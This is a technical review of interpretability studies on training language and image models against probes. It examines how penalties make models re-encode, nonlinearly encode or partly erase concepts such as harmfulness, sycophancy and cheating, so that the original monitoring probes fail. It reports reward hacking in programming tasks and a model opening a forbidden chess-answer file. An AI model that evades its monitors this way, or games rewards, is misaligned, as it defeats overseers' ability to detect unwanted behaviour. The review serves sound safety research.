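The probe also failed in a model that had largely stopped cheating, so a probe's failure is not evidence that the unwanted behaviour has survived. The researchers gave the trained models chess puzzles with a forbidden file of best moves, a task they had not trained on. The original model opened the file in 30% of puzzles, while the models trained with a penalty opened it in at most 0.4%, including the one trained with gradient through the probe.

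### Harmful answers

In Countdown, the reward also included points for reaching the target. In the experiment on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues rewarded only the internal score and added a term that limited how far the model's outputs could change. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that no longer tended to refuse, using 50 updates on harmful prompts. They then tested the original probe on 1,000 answers kept out of training.

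| Use of the score | Original probe, AUROC |
|---|---|
| No harm penalty | 0.87 |
| Gradient through the probe | 0.58–0.64 |
| Same probe's score as reward | 0.84–0.86 |

After training with gradients passed through the probe, refitted linear probes reached 0.84 to 0.86, so the models still represented harmfulness in a linearly readable form.

A further comparison isolated the activation term by adding it to a loss computed on a frozen copy. This term is a penalty whose gradient passes through the original probe and the trained model's own activations. With it, the original probe's AUROC fell by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. The rest of the training was the same, so the added gradient is the most likely cause.

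The results for behaviour resemble the invented example. The researchers scored the harmfulness of the models' answers to a standard set of prompts from 0 to 1. Training with gradient through a fixed probe reduced harmfulness only from about 0.70 to 0.53–0.62, even though the probe lost most of its ability to detect harm. Refitting the probe after every update reduced harmfulness to 0.05–0.07, but the models then answered only 36% to 52% of safe prompts that sound dangerous. The original probe failed in this version too. Refitting lets the penalty follow the concept to its current direction but doesn't keep the concept readable along the old one.

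A frozen copy gave better results on both counts. When the researchers chose the least harmful version of each model that was still useful, harmfulness was 0.01 with the frozen copy, compared with 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama with gradient through the probe. However, the models trained with the frozen copy refused more of the safe prompts, 14% to 20% compared with 2% to 10% for the others.

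Longer training sharpened the contrast. After 400 updates on Mistral with gradient through the probe, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Reversing its output would have given an AUROC of 0.70, but a researcher would need labelled examples to discover that. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, about the same gain as in a model trained without the penalty, so there was little sign of nonlinear encoding.

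The penalty applied at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient passes back through the earlier layers and changes their weights too. An original probe at a neighbouring layer is therefore not a reliable backup.

The activations also grew longer during this training. The researchers had excluded unusually long activations from the loss, and eventually many tokens had activations over the limit. A low penalty could then mean only that the penalty no longer applied to those tokens, which is another reason not to measure success by the training loss.

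With the frozen copy, the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 after 400 updates on Mistral and 0.86 after 1,000 on Llama, but the text deteriorated. Answers to harmful prompts turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which score as harmless, and Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts and Llama 58%. One would expect long training to degrade the text, since the models could lower the score only by changing what they wrote.

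These harmfulness results come from one seed per setting, so small differences such as 0.84 versus 0.86 mean little. Goodfire, the interpretability company that ran the study, develops the training methods it tested and so has an interest in their success. However, it reported that the frozen copy failed in long runs, and the gap between 0.87 and 0.58–0.64 appeared in both models.

### Penalising reliance on sycophancy

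A developer may want a model to recognise a concept without basing its decisions on it. Fel and colleagues tested this with sycophancy, here the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It becomes more sycophantic during preference optimisation, even though a language model judged fewer than 1% of the training pairs to be sycophantic.

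Their penalty was the average of

[(∇s·v)(z·v)]²

where z is an activation, v is the sycophancy direction, and s measures how strongly the model prefers the better answer in a pair. The first factor is the effect on this preference of moving the activation along v. The second is the amount of v already present in the activation. The penalty is therefore zero if the preference does not depend on v, even when the model represents sycophancy clearly.

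The method kept sycophancy close to its level before preference optimisation and preserved most of the improvement on general benchmarks. The AUROC of the original sycophancy direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe stayed at 1. The gradient passed through the model's activations in this experiment, so such a gradient does not always ruin the original probe. This is probably because training could lower this penalty by changing how later layers used the direction, without making sycophancy harder to read.

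This evidence comes from a single training run and an easy test. The researchers evaluated the probes on 192 replies built from ten fixed templates, five that apologise and give in and five that stand by the answer. A refitted probe could score perfectly just by telling the wording of the two sets apart. Some of the fall to 0.931 may also come from preference optimisation itself, which changes the model with or without a penalty.

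### Why a direction can rotate while the probe keeps working

In the harmfulness experiment, Fel and colleagues also recalculated the difference of means, the direction from the average safe answer to the average harmful one. When the gradient passed through the probe, this direction rotated by up to 62 degrees on Mistral. With the frozen copy, it still rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84.

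A probe measures activations along only one direction, so its accuracy depends on how far apart the two groups are along that direction, compared with how much each group varies. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation,

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

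Suppose a probe reads the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation, and harmful answers differ from safe ones by (3, 0) standard deviations on average. The probe's AUROC is then 0.98. If training rotates this difference by 50 degrees without changing its length, the difference becomes (1.93, 2.30). The separation along the old probe shrinks from 3 to 1.93, and if nothing else changes, the AUROC falls to 0.91.

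Training might also leave the first coordinate unchanged and add a new difference along the second, giving (3, 3.58). This direction is also 50 degrees from the original one, but the separation along the old probe is still 3 and the AUROC is still 0.98. We therefore can't tell from the angle alone whether the probe still works. The spread of the scores matters too, because the AUROC would not change if the spread and the separation both halved.

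The same formula gives rough estimates for Mistral. A 50-degree rotation at constant length would lower the AUROC from 0.87 to about 0.77. The measured value with the frozen copy was 0.84, so much of the rotation probably came from differences that the probe does not read. With gradient through the probe, the formula predicts about 0.70 even for the largest rotation, 62 degrees, but the measured value was at most 0.64, so the old probe lost more than the rotation alone would explain. These estimates assume that the probe initially pointed along the difference of means, which is approximately true at best.

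Gradient through the probe does more damage because it pushes activations along exactly the direction that the probe reads. For a linear score w·x + c, the derivative with respect to the activation x is w. There is no particular reason for other weight changes to move activations along w, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are almost at right angles to it.

A push along w harms the ranking only if it changes some scores more than others. The penalty in the harmfulness experiment was max(0, 1 + score), which has no effect on a token once its score falls below −1. High scores therefore fall more than low ones, and the gap between harmful and safe answers narrows.

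### Preference pairs and supervised fine-tuning

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two other ways of training against a probe. They used the base version of Google's Gemma 3 1B and prompted it to respond to toxic online comments.

For preference optimisation, they sampled five responses to each comment from the original model and scored each with the probe. They used the lowest-scoring response as the preferred one and the highest-scoring as the rejected one. The scores came from the original model and stayed fixed, so this is like scoring with a frozen copy of the model. In another version, a separate classifier chose the pairs based on the text of the responses.

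The supervised fine-tuning runs trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss. Because the training texts were fixed, the penalty's gradient reached the model only through the probe and the activations it reads. This setup might suit a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered internet text without becoming more toxic.

The tests covered the probes used in training, independent probes fitted on the original model but not used in training, and probes refitted on the trained model.

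| Training | Toxic answers | Training probes, AUROC | Independent probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
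| Supervised, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Wehner and Fritz conclude that preference optimisation with probes preserves detection, while supervised fine-tuning lets the model partly evade the training probes. The direction of this difference fits the two-term account, but the drop in detection under supervised fine-tuning is small, from 0.974 to 0.942 with one probe. The penalty also had almost no effect on behaviour. Toxicity fell from 38% to 35% on 100 prompts, a difference of three answers.

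The form of the penalty may explain why the probes survived so well. The researchers averaged the activations of all tokens in a batch before applying the probe, so the penalty pushed every token by the same amount. This would mostly shift the scores without changing their order. The researchers also believe the order stayed largely the same, and suggest that a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

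Their explanation for the preference results is less convincing. They suggest that preference optimisation encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses. But once a probe or classifier has chosen the pairs, the objective depends only on the probabilities of the texts and doesn't use the trained model's activations as a target. The two-term account doesn't explain the difference between probe and classifier pairs either, because neither version has an activation term.

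Noise may partly explain this. In the classifier version, the refitted probes did worse (0.770) than independent probes fitted on the original model (0.866), although refitting should normally help if there are enough examples. Wehner and Fritz used only one seed and describe their results as noisy.

Their results also show that probes can read the same concept while pointing in very different directions. Ten probes fitted to the same unchanged model on different samples of comments had an average pairwise cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. Researchers should therefore measure the angle between two probes fitted to the original model on different samples before treating the angle between an original and a refitted probe as drift.

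### Rewards from a frozen copy

Another Goodfire study used probe scores to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as facts. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma 3 12B as follows:

1. One probe locates factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates which of them are false.
2. For each suspicious claim, the model chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a suitable response.
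3. Further probes estimate whether a retraction or correction solves the problem. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, and their score forms part of the reward.

The reward also depended on whether the original model judged the response readable and on topic. The method is appealing because it is cheap. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about $344,000.

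The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of this did not come from a change in what the model writes unaided.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less without any help | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve individual claims | 13 |

The full 58% reduction also depends on generating 32 possible corrections for each claim and using the probes to help select one. Inserting corrections from the original model, without reinforcement learning, already achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. The 58% therefore reflects the combined effect of the model and its probes, not the new weights alone.

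Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the reward probes also worked on the trained model's activations. They used the probes to select the best of 32 responses, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one. The selected responses succeeded about equally often, so the probes still ranked responses usefully after training, as one would expect without an activation term. Their scores may still have changed, however. The comparison used a single seed, and the researchers say that further optimisation might change the result.

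### Whether the task explains the differences

The Countdown and harmfulness experiments suggest that an original probe mostly survives if no gradient passes through it. But Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that using a probe's score only as a penalty in the reward can still change the model's representations so that the probe gives lower scores to the same text. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems, with ten seeds per experiment. Reward hacking here means earning points through a flaw in the grading instead of solving the problem. The representations did not change in this way when the researchers dropped the flagged answers from training instead of penalising them.

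These results contradict the Countdown experiment less directly than they seem to. Even the original Countdown probe lost some accuracy when no gradient passed through it, falling from 0.98 to 0.87–0.90. The studies also measured different things. Scores can fall without changing order, so a lower average does not show how well a probe still separates good answers from bad ones.

Differences between the tasks may help explain why the studies disagree about probe scores used only as rewards. In Countdown, the model could earn full points honestly and soon learned to do so. The programming problems were much harder, and Qwen3-4B solved only about 20% of them before training. Giving up the unwanted behaviour therefore meant losing more reward, so the model had more to gain from keeping the behaviour while lowering its probe score. The task can't explain why gradient through the probe did more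 damage within each of the Goodfire experiments, because the researchers compared different uses of the score on the same task.

When Wong and colleagues made the training problems easier, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking, compared with 100% on the hard problems, which fits this explanation. However, these figures measure behaviour, not how far the representations moved. Representations also shifted in some runs where reward hacking never took hold, so the reward for keeping the behaviour can't be the whole explanation.

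The strength of the penalty also matters. Wong and colleagues found somewhat larger shifts when the penalty made up more of the reward, although the correlation was weak (0.24 in magnitude). Penalty strength could also explain why passing gradients through the probe did much less damage in the toxicity study than in the harmfulness experiment. The toxicity penalty was a small addition to an objective that rewarded the model for predicting toxic text, which probably requires it to represent toxicity. In the harmfulness experiment, the only other objective was to stay close to the original outputs.

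The Countdown runs were also shorter, at 150 updates compared with 400 for the programming runs, and their probe was a linear direction, while the programming runs used a more complex probe. To find out how much the task matters, researchers would have to keep the model, probe, penalty and number of updates the same and vary only how easily the model can earn the reward honestly.

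## Where a penalised concept moves inside the network

In most of the language-model experiments above, a refitted linear probe could detect a concept that the original probe no longer detected. Work on image models and toy networks shows that this is one of three possible outcomes when training constrains one direction but using the concept still improves performance on the task.

| Outcome | What happens at the constrained layer | Original probe | Refitted linear probe | Refitted nonlinear probe |
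|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | The concept moves to a new direction | Fails | Works | Works |
| Nonlinear encoding | The concept stays, but in a form that no linear probe reads | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Erasure | The layer no longer carries the concept | Fails | Fails | Fails |

No probe detects erasure directly. Researchers infer it when every probe they try has failed, and a more flexible one might still have succeeded.

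### Why a removed concept comes back

The simplest constraint is a *projection*, which subtracts from each activation its component along one direction. It corresponds to an extremely strong penalty on that direction. Fel and colleagues work out what happens next in a network with two linear layers. An encoder W turns the input x into an activation z = Wx, a projection P removes the unwanted direction, and a final layer with weights w, called the head, makes the prediction

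ŷ = w·Pz

Training minimises half the squared error. If δ = ŷ − y is the error on one example, E[δx] is the average of δ times x over the data, and η is the step size, one step of training changes the weights by

ΔW = −η (Pw) E[δx]ᵀ

Δw = −η PW E[δx]

Each column of W determines where the encoder writes one of the inputs. The first equation means that every column moves along the same direction, Pw, the part of the head that remains after the projection. How far a column moves depends on how strongly its input correlates with the error.

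Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is their sum. The encoder is the identity and the head is (1, 1), so the model predicts perfectly. A developer who doesn't want the model to use x₂ then projects out the second axis.

1. The head receives (x₁, 0), so the prediction is x₁ and the error is δ = −x₂.
2. The error has no correlation with x₁, and E[δx₂] = −1.
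3. The part of the head still in use is Pw = (1, 0).
4. With a step size of 0.1, the column for x₂ changes by −0.1 × (1, 0) × (−1) = (0.1, 0). The column for x₁ and the head do not change.

After one step, the head receives (x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0), so the unwanted input has a weight of 0.1 on the remaining axis. After two steps, that weight is 0.19. If training continues in very small steps, both inputs end up with a weight of about 0.84 on that axis, the head's weight on it grows to about 1.19, and the model predicts perfectly again.

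The encoder still writes x₂ on the second axis throughout, because no gradient passes back through the projection along that axis. An original probe placed just before the projection therefore keeps working perfectly, while one on the head's input has to be refitted. Researchers who report that a probe survived this kind of intervention need to say whether the probe sits before or after it.

Removing the concept more carefully does not slow its return. Neither Pw nor E[δx₂] depends on how much of x₂ has already returned, so the new encoding grows at full speed from the first step. In simulations by Fel and colleagues, an imperfect projection changed where this growth started but hardly affected its speed. The speed depends on how much the task needs the concept. If the target did not depend on x₂, the error would not correlate with x₂ and training would not restore it.

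How long training lasts also matters when the unwanted input resembles a useful one. The model can then recover some of its accuracy by giving more weight to the useful input, which happens faster than fully restoring its reliance on the unwanted one. In a simplified version of the linear model where the two inputs have a correlation of 0.95, stopping when only about 2% of the extra loss remains leaves the model relying on the unwanted input 53% as much as before. With uncorrelated inputs, the same recovery in loss would bring its reliance back to 86%. Training to the end fully restores the reliance in both cases.

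### Why the new encoding overlaps with useful features

The unwanted input, x₂, reappears along Pw because that is the only direction in which a small change to the activation affects the prediction. Adding x₂ along a direction the head gives no weight would not change the error, so the gradient does not favour it. The head already uses Pw to read the useful inputs, so the concept returns along the same direction as the features the developer wants to keep.

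Erasing the concept again would then remove useful features too. Suppose the developer notices after one step that x₂ influences the prediction again. They keep the first projection and also project out the direction along which x₂ now reaches the head. This direction is the first axis, which also carries x₁, so the second projection removes all of x₁ along with the unwanted weight of 0.1, and the head receives nothing. A real model has many more dimensions and would lose only part of its useful features. Longer training also reduces the overlap, because the head keeps changing and the two kinds of feature slowly move apart.

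The same push exists in transformers and other residual networks, where the gradient travels back through the residual stream to every layer before the projection. Fel and colleagues show that the gradient pushes all of these layers to write the concept back along directions that later layers read. This fits their finding that penalising a model's reliance on sycophancy changed the weights mostly in the few layers leading up to the penalised one.

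### Land and water behind the birds

Fel and colleagues studied these effects in a large model using their own version of Waterbirds, a set of composite images of birds on land or water backgrounds. In their 2,066 training images, every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The test images showed each bird on both backgrounds. The main score was *worst-group accuracy*, the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

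They trained DINOv2, an image model from Meta, together with a small classifier on top. To find the background direction, they took 64 birds, showed each on both backgrounds, and averaged the differences in activations. They then penalised the classifier's reliance on this direction. One version, called Gradient, squares the effect of moving the activation along the direction:

(∇s·v)²

where s is the classifier's output and v is the direction. Another, Gradient × Input, is the penalty they used against sycophancy, which multiplies that effect by the activation's component along v before squaring. Without a penalty, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. With the various penalties they tried at the last layer, it was between 93% and 97.7%.

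These results come from runs that recalculated the direction during training. When the researchers instead kept penalising the original direction, worst-group accuracy still rose, but the background direction moved away from the penalised one. The background direction barely moved in a model trained without a penalty, so the penalty probably caused the shift. The classifier had become insensitive to the old direction while the encoder represented the background along a new one, as the linear model predicts.

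Recalculating the direction lets the penalty follow the concept. In a comparison with ten seeds, the researchers recalculated it every 50, 500 or 5,000 steps. After each recalculation, the strength of the background in the activations and the classifier's use of it both fell sharply. With 50-step intervals, neither had much time to recover, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95% after the first recalculation and stayed there. With 5,000-step intervals, both grew back between recalculations, and accuracy dropped temporarily after each one. No single interval suits every model, because how quickly a model re-encodes the concept depends on the learning rate and on how much the concept would help with the task. Each recalculation also removes the accuracy the model had just recovered, which again pushes the model to encode the concept in a new direction.

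### When the background disappears

Even when the direction is kept up to date, a model can satisfy the Gradient × Input penalty in two ways, because the product is zero if either factor is zero. The classifier can stop using the background, or the encoder can stop representing it along the penalised direction. The Gradient penalty has no input factor, so shrinking the background's component along that direction does not directly lower the penalty.

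Fel and colleagues compared the average activations for the four combinations of bird type and background. Under Gradient, the averages moved but stayed apart, so the background remained readable. Under Gradient × Input with an updated direction, the land and water averages for each type of bird merged. They then scaled the gradient that flows through the activation factor. The original probe kept working when this gradient was small but failed abruptly above a threshold, which was lower for stronger penalties. By blocking this gradient, developers can reduce a model's reliance on a concept while keeping the concept readable.

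The researchers interpret the collapse as erasure, but "partial erasure" is more accurate. Equal averages alone would not show erasure, since nonlinear encoding can also produce them. Refitted nonlinear probes also got worse, which is better evidence. But in runs that tracked the probes throughout training, refitted linear and nonlinear probes on DINOv2 both fell from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.84, still well above chance, while the original direction fell almost to chance. The same penalty on ResNet-50, an older type of image network, left the background linearly readable throughout, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the penalty.

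Some penalties avoided all three outcomes. The Gradient penalty and two related versions kept the original probe's AUROC near 1 at the last layer. Every reliance penalty kept it between 0.98 and 1 when applied at layer 9 instead, with worst-group accuracy between 85.9% and 93.8%. The models in these runs relied much less on the background but still represented it where the original probe could read it.

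### Equal averages and different covariances

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure. The paper proves that a concept is linearly erased, meaning no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, exactly when the average activation is the same in every class. The proof covers every convex loss, including the usual training losses for classifiers. For such a loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss on that class's average activation. If the averages are equal, giving every example the classifier's output for that shared average does at least as well.

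For a concept that is either present or absent, the method replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − d (g·(x − μ))

where μ is the overall average, d is the difference of means, and g is the direction of a linear probe, scaled so that g·d = 1. The probe estimates how much of the concept is present, and the method subtracts that amount along the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Among all linear adjustments that make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least.

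Whether an edit removes a concept completely depends on the direction it changes. In the earlier example, the activation is (c + s, s), where the concept c is 1 or −1, and the best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first. LEACE subtracts c from the first coordinate and leaves (s, s), which contains no trace of the concept. Projecting out the probe's own direction would leave (s + c/2, s + c/2), from which a new linear probe could still partly read c. In a toy network built by Fel and colleagues, projecting out a probe's direction left the concept perfectly readable by another linear probe and did not change the model's accuracy. So if a refitted probe works after such a projection, the concept may never have moved.

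The researchers also applied LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2 while all the model's weights continued to train. They measured how well different probes could read the background after the erasure.

| Probe at layer 9 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original linear probe | 0.44 |
| Refitted linear probe | 0.59 |
| Nonlinear probes, original and refitted | above 0.98 |

The background was no longer represented linearly at layer 9, but later layers restored its linear form, and both linear probes worked again within two layers. When the researchers applied erasure at the last layer instead, the nonlinear probe failed too.

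*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when both groups have the same average, because AUROC compares pairs of examples. If one group scores −1, −1 and 2 and the other scores 0, 0 and 0, both average 0, but the first group ranks higher in only three of nine pairs, an AUROC of 0.33. This may partly explain why the linear AUROCs are 0.44 and 0.59 rather than exactly 0.5. Differences between the images used for fitting and testing may also contribute.

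A concept can remain readable despite equal averages if the layer stores its product with another feature. Let u be 1 for water and −1 for land, and let c be a useful feature of the bird, such as beak length, with 1 for long and −1 for short. Suppose both values of c are equally common on each background, and the layer stores c in one coordinate and uc in another. Images with water produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and images with land produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear probe can separate them. But their covariances differ, because the two coordinates always have the same sign for water and opposite signs for land. A nonlinear probe can recover the background exactly by multiplying the coordinates, since c × uc = u.

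Ordinary network layers produce such products without any special training. For these values of c and u, a single ReLU unit that adds the two computes

ReLU(c + u) = ½ (1 + c + u + cu)

Linear erasure removes the term u but not the term cu. When the inputs vary in size, the product is compressed but keeps its sign. In an untrained toy network, Fel and colleagues found that after linear erasure, a linear probe explained none of the variance of an unwanted input, but a nonlinear probe still explained 94% to 95% of it. A nonlinear probe's success after a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the penalty caused nonlinear encoding. Researchers should also erase the linear part in the earlier snapshot and test a nonlinear probe there, to see whether the nonlinear encoding was already present.

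In the bird case, the researchers confirmed that the averages matched and the covariances differed, which shows that the information was in the covariances. They did not show that DINOv2 stored exactly this kind of product.

LEACE also produced the overlap that the linear model predicts. In runs at the last layer, the researchers recalculated the erasure at every training step and measured activations just before applying it. The cosine between the background direction and the direction that separates the two types of bird rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2 and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50. As the overlap grew, erasing the background removed more of what the model needed to recognise the bird. But when the researchers penalised reliance on sycophancy in a language model, the sycophancy direction stayed almost at right angles to the direction the model learned from preference training.

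### How often researchers recalculate the direction

If a fixed projection leads to re-encoding, recalculating it more often might prevent it. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with one ReLU block before the projection and another after it, recalculating the projection at different intervals over 6,000 steps. The labels depended on six useful inputs and one unwanted one.

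| Measurement | Every 10 steps or more often | Every 20, 50 or 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the unwanted input that a linear probe explains | at most 1.4% | 90–93% |
| Model's accuracy just after a new erasure | 0.80 | about 0.50 |

The best possible accuracy was 0.806, or 0.652 without the unwanted input. With longer intervals, the model rebuilt a linear encoding that a refitted probe could easily find. A new erasure then pushed accuracy well below 0.652 because it also removed useful inputs. With short intervals, the linear probe found almost nothing, but the model's accuracy showed it was still using the unwanted input. A nonlinear probe explained 99% of that input's variance.

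The linear encoding comes back quickly because the head can use it immediately. The product and the later block's ability to decode it both develop slowly, because the product helps only once the block can decode it, and the block gets little training signal to do so until the product is strong. But each recalculation of the projection removes the linear encoding and leaves the product in place. If this happens often enough, the product eventually becomes the main encoding.

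The boundary between 10 and 20 steps comes from a single seed. In a related experiment with five seeds, recalculating every 20 steps produced nonlinear encoding in every run. For the first 500 steps, a linear probe could read the rebuilt input well just before each recalculation. By step 600 to 800, a new erasure no longer noticeably reduced the model's accuracy, and a linear probe eventually explained only 12% to 27% of the variance. Models with a fixed projection kept a linear encoding. Both experiments suggest that frequent recalculation favours nonlinear encoding, but the required frequency differs between them, and neither gives a number usable for a language model.

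The later layers must also be able to use the product. When the researchers removed the block after the projection and recalculated the projection every 20 steps, accuracy fell to chance, about 0.50. A linear head can't decode a product, and each erasure removed more of the useful inputs. A concept can therefore be present at a layer, and readable by a nonlinear probe, without helping the model with its task. Measuring accuracy just after a new erasure shows whether the model still depends on the concept in any form.

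Frequent refitting did not have this effect in the harmfulness experiments on language models. But those experiments penalised a probe's score instead of projecting out a direction, so they do not directly test the prediction from the toy network.

Fel and colleagues also do not claim to have found every way a concept can remain in a model despite a constraint. A model might combine the concept with several other features, or spread it across layers or token positions. Detecting each of these would probably require a different kind of probe.

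### An earlier warning from text classifiers

Researchers encountered a version of this problem years before they trained large language models against probes. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small recurrent network to predict from a tweet's words whether its emoji had been positive or negative. They wanted the network's encoder, which turns the tweet into a vector, to carry no information about the tweet writer's race. The race labels were estimates based on location and wording.

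They used *adversarial training*. A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict race from the vector, while the encoder was penalised when the adversary succeeded. By the end of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judging by this accuracy alone, one would have concluded that the vector no longer contained information about race.

The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets the encoder had never seen. Such a classifier had reached 64.5% without adversarial training, so adversarial training removed only some of the information. The same gap appeared for gender and age. Larger adversaries, stronger penalties and groups of adversaries sometimes narrowed the gap, but none closed it in every case.

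The adversary kept learning, so it is more like a probe refitted at every step than an original probe. It was also nonlinear and as flexible as the classifier that succeeded, so greater flexibility can't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that the adversary had to follow a changing encoder, while the new classifier could learn from a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg called the gap surprising and did not fully explain it, but they ruled out that the encoder had removed the information only from its training tweets. They advised researchers not to trust the adversary's score and to always check with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data.

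### What a silent latent may mean

Researchers tested these outcomes with probes, not old SAEs, so the consequences for feature maps are inferred. An old SAE latent responds to activations much as an original linear probe with a threshold does, so the same changes should be able to stop it from activating.

Suppose an image model's SAE has a latent for water backgrounds that stops firing on pictures of lakes after further training. The layer may have stopped representing water. It may instead represent water along a new direction, in which case a refitted linear probe should find it and an SAE trained on the later model may have a new latent for it. Or the layer may now represent water only in combination with other features, in which case a refitted linear probe would also fail. The latent is inactive in all three cases, so to tell them apart, researchers need to fit new linear and nonlinear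 probes on the later model using labelled pictures with and without water.

A new SAE might give a misleading picture of a nonlinear encoding. In the beak example, it could have one latent along (1, 1) and another along (−1, −1), each with a threshold high enough that it fires for only one of the four activations. The first would fire for long beaks on water and the second for short beaks on water. Together they would detect water perfectly, even though no linear probe on the activations could. But a researcher looking for a single latent labelled "water" would not find one, and might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents water.

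Latents for other concepts could change too. The linear model restored x₂ on the axis that had carried only x₁, and by the end both inputs had equal weight there. A latent that read this axis would keep firing on x₁ and start to fire on x₂, so its old label would describe only half of what it detects. After training that penalises a concept, it therefore makes sense to recheck the labels of latents for features the task depends on, as well as the label of the latent for the penalised concept.

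A latent that still fires can also be misleading. If a projection removes a concept after the layer that the SAE reads, the latent still responds to the original encoding, but later layers no longer receive it. The latent could then pass tests of its firing pattern and label even though steering along its direction has no effect.

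## Training networks to be easier to interpret

Penalising a single concept can make it harder to read, but developers can also train a network to have more readable internals. This carries a similar danger, because the network may satisfy the constraint, for example by having few active neurons, while part of its computation moves somewhere researchers do not look. Evidence that such training works is therefore stronger when researchers measure readability with a tool that was not used in the training. If the network will be trained further, it also matters whether the benefit lasts once the constraint is removed.

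### An activation function that favours single neurons

Each neuron in a feedforward layer passes its value through an activation function. The usual functions treat every neuron separately, which does little to stop a network from spreading a concept over many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax, which is exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all neurons in the layer, so the neurons compete. Suppose a layer has four neurons and a concept uses only one of them, with the values (4, 0, 0, 0). SoLU returns about (3.79, 0, 0, 0), which reduces the vector's length only from 4 to 3.79. If the concept is spread evenly instead, as (2, 2, 2, 2), the vector also has a length of 4, but SoLU shrinks it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a length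 of 1. A concept can therefore have a larger effect if it has its own neuron.

On its own, SoLU made a network perform like an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers removed this performance loss by adding a LayerNorm, a step that subtracts the average entry from a vector and rescales the result to a standard length. With it, SoLU networks of up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary networks between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

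Three of the researchers then judged neurons without knowing which kind of network each came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at passages that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In networks with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in standard networks to about 60% in SoLU networks. In the largest network, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. That is a difference of 5 neurons, from 20 out of 60 to 25 out of 60, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer network with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU networks, so the normalisation probably accounts for part of the gain.

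### Features hidden in small activations

The LayerNorm may also have let features stay spread across neurons despite the new activation function. Suppose a concept produces the values (1, 1, −1, −1) across all four neurons. SoLU shrinks them to about (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06), but LayerNorm, ignoring its learned adjustments, scales them back up to (1, 1, −1, −1). It turns the single-neuron concept's (3.79, 0, 0, 0) into about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), a vector of the same length. Later layers therefore receive both concepts at full strength, while a researcher who looks at the neurons before the LayerNorm sees one large value and several small ones that seem unimportant.

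Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a trained network. One of them sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", mostly as descriptions of body parts. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, and the researcher knew which examples were which. But the result fits the recovery in performance, and the group suspects that many features the network needs are harder to study in this network than in an ordinary one.

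The human judges could not have noticed this problem because they looked only at strong activations. SoLU makes these cleaner, even though the training did not use a readability score. In a later note, the researchers say they are more pessimistic about this measure because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. The rise from 35% to 60% therefore shows that more neurons have a clear main meaning, but not that researchers can see more of the network's computation.

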